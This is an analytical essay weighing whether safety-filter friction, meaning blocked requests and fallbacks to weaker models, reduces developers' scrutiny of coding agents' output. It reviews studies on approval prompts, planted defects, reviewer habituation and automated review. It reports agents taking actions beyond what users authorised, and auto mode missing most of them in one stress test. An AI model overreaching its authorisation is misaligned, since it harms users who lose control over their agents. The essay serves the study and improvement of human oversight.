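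But finding a defect also adds time, because someone who spots the missing refund has to change the code, or ask the agent to, and then run it again. The 10.8 minutes include this work. If the repair took three minutes, successful participants would have spent only two minutes longer than the others on everything else. Suspicion could also have caused the longer review, since people look longer once something seems wrong.

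Participants also decided when to move on. Those who missed a defect after six minutes generally stopped because they were satisfied, so extra time would have helped only if something had prompted them to keep looking. The differences between tasks also suggest that more time alone doesn't improve results. Participants spent the least time on the billing task and did best on it, while almost nine minutes on the back-to-back classes task led to one success in 12. To measure the effect of review time, researchers would have to give some people five minutes and others ten to review the same code.

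Participants also spent more of the task without typing when they caught the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking, though they could have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent to make a repair. A prompt that appears only after the user stops typing could therefore interrupt her while she is working out what happens to refunds.

In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI use at hackathons, participants who preferred to review code in small pieces said that under deadline pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. These are self-reports, and the pressure came from the event's schedule, not from a safety filter.

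### Tools that make checking quicker

Two experiments tested whether a better display of an agent's work could help people check it faster. In both, the agent had searched the web instead of writing code, and participants had about five minutes per task.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. The ordinary display showed a long log and screenshots. The new display added a list of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence for each. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

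When participants accepted a wrong answer, though, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The list may have contributed, because it put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people live copies of the web pages an agent had relied on, with its searches and filters still in place. In one case, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched Highland Park instead. The user could see the wrong location on the page and change it there. Participants who reached a correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the live pages and 168 seconds with ordinary logs and source links. Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the live pages and 17 of 28 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.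 They were again more confident with the live pages.

Saving around 40 seconds per check didn't visibly reduce error detection in either experiment. The tools mostly saved people from searching through logs, so this is evidence against treating time spent checking as a direct measure of scrutiny. Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest loss in detection, and neither varied the time limit. A developer who lost ten minutes to a filter would need about 15 such checks to make up the time.

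She might not spend the saved time on scrutiny anyway. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), participants with a better display for monitoring several coding agents ran 3.25 at once, about one more than without it. One of the 16 participants disliked the new display and admitted to "not thinking as hard" while using it. AI help can also take up attention. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. According to the paper, they had to manage the assistant as well as understand the code. Programmers using a filter would have to manage that too.

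### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure didn't make participants more careful with the agent's next piece of work, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

However, timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.046). The researchers suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention before one success restores their trust.

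The 9% rate accounts for most of the contrast, but it comes from 11 tasks done by only six people. The other group's 12 fixes in 24 tasks are not reliably better than the 14 in 36 when the silent defect came first. If the alert's effect had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The correct task may have made people complacent, but those six participants also always met the silent defect last in the round, when they may have wanted to finish. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, although only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The paper's totals also disagree by one, since 40% of 35 is 14 successes and the two groups add up to 13. One more success among the 11 tasks would double that group's rate.

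There is better support for alerting people by showing them how their earlier solutions really performed. Participants saw these results for their first three solutions between rounds, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant to the task and they were better at interpreting the results. After failing a task, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone received the feedback before the second round.

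### Could a blocked request have the same effect?

A developer learns from a failed check that the agent's code is wrong, and participants learned from the feedback between rounds that passing the checks hadn't been enough. She learns neither from a blocked request, but the interruption might still make her generally more alert for a while. Two experiments on AI systems that sometimes decline to answer offer some indirect evidence of this.

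Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of its remaining answers were false. Participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones on a five-point scale, and refusals did not reliably widen or narrow this gap.

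This study is unusually close to a randomised test of request friction, but the refusals barely inconvenienced participants. They had no message to rewrite and no work waiting, and they were rating a chatbot's answers, not reviewing what an agent had done. The result is therefore little help in predicting the effect of spending ten minutes trying to get past a filter. It is more informative about alerting, because "I'm unable to answer that question" gives people more reason to doubt an AI's knowledge than a safety block does, and even that didn't make them more sceptical of its other answers. However, the questions came in random order, so Nahar and colleagues couldn't examine the answer straight after a refusal, where a brief alerting effect would appear.

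Gaps in an AI's help can even make some people more likely to accept its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, people who considered themselves experts took the AI's advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% when it had advised on everything. Other participants took the advice slightly less often after the AI had withheld some, but that difference could be due to chance. The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether the experts would have accepted bad advice too. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater acceptance to having fewer recommendations to weigh up. A blocked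 request doesn't reduce a developer's work in the same way, because the developer still has to deal with it.

Warnings about answers may also have mixed effects. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied a tool that adds warnings about AI risks to chatbot conversations. Users said that a warning made them examine a response more closely, but they also reported verifying responses less often while the tool was active, and some described it as a safety net. The paper cautions that they may have been using chatbots for different things at the time. If the effect is real, a developer who often sees filter notices might assume that something is checking the agent's work for her, even though a classifier that looks for cyberattacks isn't designed to flag a missing refund.

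## Comparing the cases and estimating the net effect

This table compares the seven cases. The last column uses "attention", "scrutiny" and "harm" for the three links of the crowding-out claim: friction takes users' attention, they would otherwise have spent that attention on scrutiny, and less scrutiny lets more harm through. The channel column shows whether the friction reaches people in the same form as the thing they have to check. For example, a prompt for a harmless command looks just like a prompt for a dangerous one.

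| Case | Kind of friction | Same channel? | Exposure randomised? | What researchers or companies measured | Link it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests and switched models | Request friction | No | No | How often fallbacks occur | Attention |
| Laboratory watches | Mostly none | Does not apply | Yes, in many experiments | Rare signals detected | Scrutiny, weakly, because detection falls even without friction |
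| Hospital alarms and drug alerts | False or unneeded alarms | Yes | No | Response times and overrides | Scrutiny, with mixed results |
| Browser warnings | Routine notices and badly timed messages | In some experiments | Yes, in the main experiments | Warnings ignored or accepted | Scrutiny, for similar messages or overlapping tasks |
| Approval prompts in Claude Code | Approval friction | Yes | Unclear | Dangerous commands rejected | Scrutiny and harm |
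| Fewer permission prompts | Approval friction | Yes | Mostly | Overreach blocked | Scrutiny, but without supporting it |
| Hidden errors in code | Visible failures, no filter | Yes | Only the order of tasks | Silent defects fixed | Harm |

People became less careful mainly when the friction looked like what they had to check, or arrived while they were busy. A blocked request looks nothing like an agent's code, and it usually stops the agent while the user deals with it. If blocked requests reduce scrutiny, the most likely causes are lost time and interruption.

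Applying results from one row to another is risky. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

### Why detection rates differ so much

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 39% of the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach.

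Much of the gap probably comes from how often something was wrong. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more harmless ones. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, and the programmers' agent got four of its six tasks wrong at first.

In Wolfe's visual searches, detection fell from 93% to 70% as targets became rare, a drop of about 0.95 standard deviations. An equal drop in standard deviations would lower Yan's 60% to roughly 24%, most of the way to 13.6%. Searching pictures is a different task from approving commands, so this shows only that rarity could explain most of the difference.

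The prompts' wording also helped Yan's participants. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and hid the technical name behind an icon. Anyone can decide whether they want a $25 lounge pass, whereas a line of shell code is hard for most people to judge at a glance. The programmers had an even harder task because nothing on the screen described the defect.

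Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise. They had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first or never do, which probably put them on their guard. Anthropic's testers didn't know that their approvals were what mattered.

Like Anthropic's testers, the developer with the shop gets technical prompts and rarely sees a dangerous command. She has much more to lose than they did, so her detection rate could well be higher.

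### Reviewers who see agents' code for months

All three agent studies were too short to show how scrutiny changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten of them.

Reviewers approved code written by AI agents in 30.1% of the first half of their reviews and 36.8% of the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over that period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

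Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read every line. The agents also received updates that year, and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so the code may have improved enough to make the extra approvals reasonable.

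Whatever the cause, approvals rose and comments fell even though the study identified no change in filters. A company that compared users' scrutiny before and after adding a filter could therefore blame the filter for a decline that would have happened anyway.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask how many of an agent's actions a person should review. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a chosen score to a reviewer and let the rest run. No people took part, and a formula stood in for the reviewer:

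r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability (her chance of catching a harmful action) after ℓ reviews, and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

| Capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Harm passed at the best setting | Harm passed if she reviews everything |
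|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 risky actions get through at the best setting, compared with 47 if she reviews everything.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that the reviewer gets tired. If she never did, she would catch every harmful action she saw, and it would always be best to show her all of them.

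The pattern also depends on how well the software chooses which actions skip her review. Her reliability never falls below 20%, so every additional review gives her some chance of catching harm and can't undo anything she has already caught. If the software skipped actions at random, reviewing everything would still be best on average, however tired she got. Skipping helps only if most of the skipped actions are harmless.

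Real reviewers may start out much worse than the simulated one. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches at maximum fatigue, so the simulation is better evidence that a limit could exist than of where it is.

Blocked requests don't appear in the formula because only reviews tire the simulated reviewer. If one blocked request were as tiring as ten reviews, two blocked requests would use up 20 of her 25 fresh reviews. Nobody has measured how tiring a blocked request is compared with a review.

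### A formula for the net effect

The harm that friction causes has to be set against the harm the safeguard prevents:

Net benefit = B − N × p × (d₀ − d₁) × L

B is the harm the safeguard prevents, and N is the number of agent results that users check. A share p of those results is harmful. Users detect a share d₀ of the harmful results without friction and d₁ with it, and each one they miss causes harm L.

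Suppose users check 1,000 results, and assume that 2% of them, or 20, are harmful. For the detection rate, we can use the fall from 17% to 5% that Anthropic found between the start of a session and after 50 or more prompts. Users would then catch one harmful result instead of 3.4, so 2.4 more would get through.

This assumes that everyone encounters the friction. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch. If friction affects 5% of results, the number of extra misses drops to 0.12 per 1,000 results, or about one in 8,300.

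Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | Extra misses per 1,000 results |
|---|---|
| 2% harmful, detection falls from 17% to 5%, all results affected | 2.4 |
| The same, with 5% of results affected | 0.12 |
| The same, with 5% of sessions affected, each containing four times as many results as other sessions | 0.42 |
| The same, for a security team with half its results affected | 1.2 |
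| 0.1% harmful, detection falls from 17% to 5%, 5% of results affected | 0.006 |
| 20% of code defective, detection falls from 39% to 29%, 5% of results affected | 1.0 |

A defect that displays the wrong refund costs far less than a deleted database, so the last figure isn't necessarily worse than the others.

The fall from 17% to 5% probably overstates the crowding-out effect, because it came from a long run of approval prompts, not from blocked requests.

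Friction affects far more results in some fields than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

The share of harmful results also depends partly on who judges them. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the share needing attention was 64% for the first and 30% for the second.

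These numbers also may not hold outside software. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can check much of an agent's coding work and that errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. The same fall in detection could let more harm through where there are fewer automatic checks.

### When one catastrophe outweighs everything else

A filter against biological weapons might prevent nothing for years and then prevent one enormous disaster. Suppose agents produce a billion results a year and each missed harm costs $10,000. If friction causes users to miss 0.12 more harms per 1,000 results, it costs $1.2 billion a year. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the filter breaks even by lowering its yearly probability by 0.12 percentage points.

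If the filter lowers the probability by one percentage point, its expected benefit is $10 billion, about eight times the cost of the friction. If it lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, the benefit is $100 million and the friction costs twelve times as much. Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends mostly on a tiny probability that is very hard to estimate.

Anthropic's tests support part of the case for a large benefit. Its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them in that test. More than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that generally gets past the safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. These results suggest that the filters are hard to bypass. They don't measure how many people would have attempted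 an attack, or how many would have succeeded with Fable's help.

A company also usually has options besides keeping its current filter or having none. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Compared with waiting, the main benefit of launching with the broad filter was earlier access to the model, since a delay would also have prevented misuse during that time.

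By August, Anthropic had a classifier that flagged far fewer harmless requests than the old filter and still generally caught dangerous ones. Keeping the old filter after that would have meant much more friction for little extra protection. So even if a very large B justifies having a filter, it may not justify every false positive.

### Users who switch safeguards off or take more care

Friction has other effects on users, which need their own terms:

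Net benefit = B − N × p × L × [e(d₀ − d₁) + s(d₀ − dₛ) − a(dₐ − d₀)]

Now e is the share of results that users check less well because of friction, s is the share belonging to users who have switched off a safeguard because of friction, and a is the share belonging to users whom friction has made more careful. The detection rates for the last two groups are dₛ and dₐ. Each result counts in only one group.

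If each share is 5%, with 20 harmful results in 1,000 as before, crowding out adds 0.12 misses. Users who turn off approval prompts add another 0.17, because they go from catching 17% of harmful results to catching none. If the more careful users catch 27% instead of 17%, they prevent 0.10 misses. The net effect is 0.19 extra misses, with users who turn off prompts adding more than distracted users do.

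Switching off does far more damage when it also removes an automatic safeguard. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and bypass mode removes that protection. If 5% of results came from users who had left auto mode for bypass mode, there would be about 0.89 extra misses instead of 0.17. A user who turns a safeguard off out of annoyance may also not think to turn it back on later. Nobody knows how many users turn safeguards off because of blocked requests.

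The evidence that some users become more careful comes mostly from cases where agents made visible mistakes. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A blocked request doesn't reveal a mistake like this, so it probably prompts fewer users to take more care.

A fallback to a weaker model can also raise the share of faulty results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the model may not explain the whole difference. If a fallback raised the share of defective code from 20% to 22%, a reviewer who catches 39% of defects would miss about 12 more per 1,000 results. She would miss 20 more if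 the share stayed at 20% but distraction lowered her detection rate by ten percentage points.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes in the formula | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More precise classifiers | Fewer results affected by friction (lower e) | They may miss more misuse (lower B) |
| Visible fallbacks | Better detection in affected answers | A filter that users can see may have to be broader (higher e) |
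| Fewer but weightier approvals | Better detection in the actions shown | Users can't catch anything in the actions not shown |
| Automated review | Fewer harmful actions get through (lower p) | Users may run more agents and produce more work (higher N) |

More precise classifiers are the most direct remedy for blocked requests because users don't have to do anything. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the same cut applied to all fallbacks, the share of results affected would drop from 5% to 0.75%, and extra misses would drop from 0.12 to 0.018. Progress may not be steady, though. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that users "may experience more false positives" while the company adapts its classifiers to new threats.

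Visible fallbacks help users focus on the answers that need checking, as the dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguard showed, but they don't reduce the total attention users need to give.

The benefit of cutting approval prompts depends on how many there were to begin with. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but users did not block more overreach. Turan's formula would predict this for a reviewer with a capacity of 25, who would not yet be tired after 18 prompts. A developer who answers 200 prompts in a day would benefit more from a reduction.

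Automated review could reduce harmful actions the most. Even without friction, users who catch 17% of dangerous commands miss 16.6 out of 20, so removing all the friction from the earlier example would reduce misses by only 0.12. An automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands would let only 2.2 through.

Auto mode may do much worse when the user's instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. At that rate, about 16 of 20 harmful actions would get through. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and Yan describes its prompts as deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work, though real users also give vague instructions.

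Automated review can also leave people with more to check. Anthropic reports that at companies that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive teams may simply have adopted it first. If auto mode did cause the increase, a team that shipped 1,000 changes would ship 1,250. If 20% of changes are defective and 39% of the defects are caught, missed defects would rise from 122 to about 153. Auto mode wouldn't offset that rise, because it isn't designed to find defects such as a missing refund.

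None of these four remedies reduces L, the harm from each miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website where the agent can propose changes but cannot write to the live database or publish a page. With that restriction, the developer's shop would have survived even if she had approved the command without reading it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option to undo the action later. Limits like these protect careless users as well as distracted ones, so they are useful whether or not the crowding-out claim is true.

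### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the claim directly by giving some people false blocks at random before they review an agent's work. Programmers would use a coding agent to build a small feature, with a fixed time to finish, in one of three groups:

- The first group would work without interruption.
- The second would have a harmless request blocked and would have to rewrite it before the agent continued.
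- The third would wait just as long because of an ordinary technical delay.

Everyone would then review the same code, which would pass its tests but contain one planted defect. If the delayed group did worse than the uninterrupted one, lost time would be a likely cause. If the blocked group did worse still, dealing with the filter would have an effect beyond the lost time.

The experiment would need many people. Dissanayake and colleagues found a detection rate of 39%, and a fall to 29% would be large enough to matter. The number needed in each group is about:

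7.85 × (0.39 × 0.61 + 0.29 × 0.71) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 348

The 7.85 comes from two common standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Three groups of 350 would total 1,050 people, almost exactly the number of testers Anthropic hired for its own experiment. Each group would need about 1,450 people to detect a fall of only five points.

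The choice of defect also matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and friction can hardly reduce detection of a defect that almost nobody finds. Randomly assigning several defects of medium difficulty would work better. Each person should review only one, because participants in that study became much better at finding defects after seeing their results. Some people should review correct code instead, so that researchers can tell whether friction makes reviewers worse at recognising defects or less willing to object.

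Stakes are harder to reproduce. One of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes", so they put in less effort. A bonus for finding the defect would help, but it might also make people more suspicious than they are at work. A longer version could vary the number of blocks to see whether the first one makes people more alert and later ones wear them down. It could also let people turn off approval prompts, which would show how many do so after being blocked.

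A company could test this on real users without deliberately adding false blocks. When it has a more precise classifier ready, it could release it to a random half of its users first, then compare how often each half rejects, corrects or later has to repair the agent's work. The later repairs would matter most, because users who reject less might be checking less or might have less to reject.
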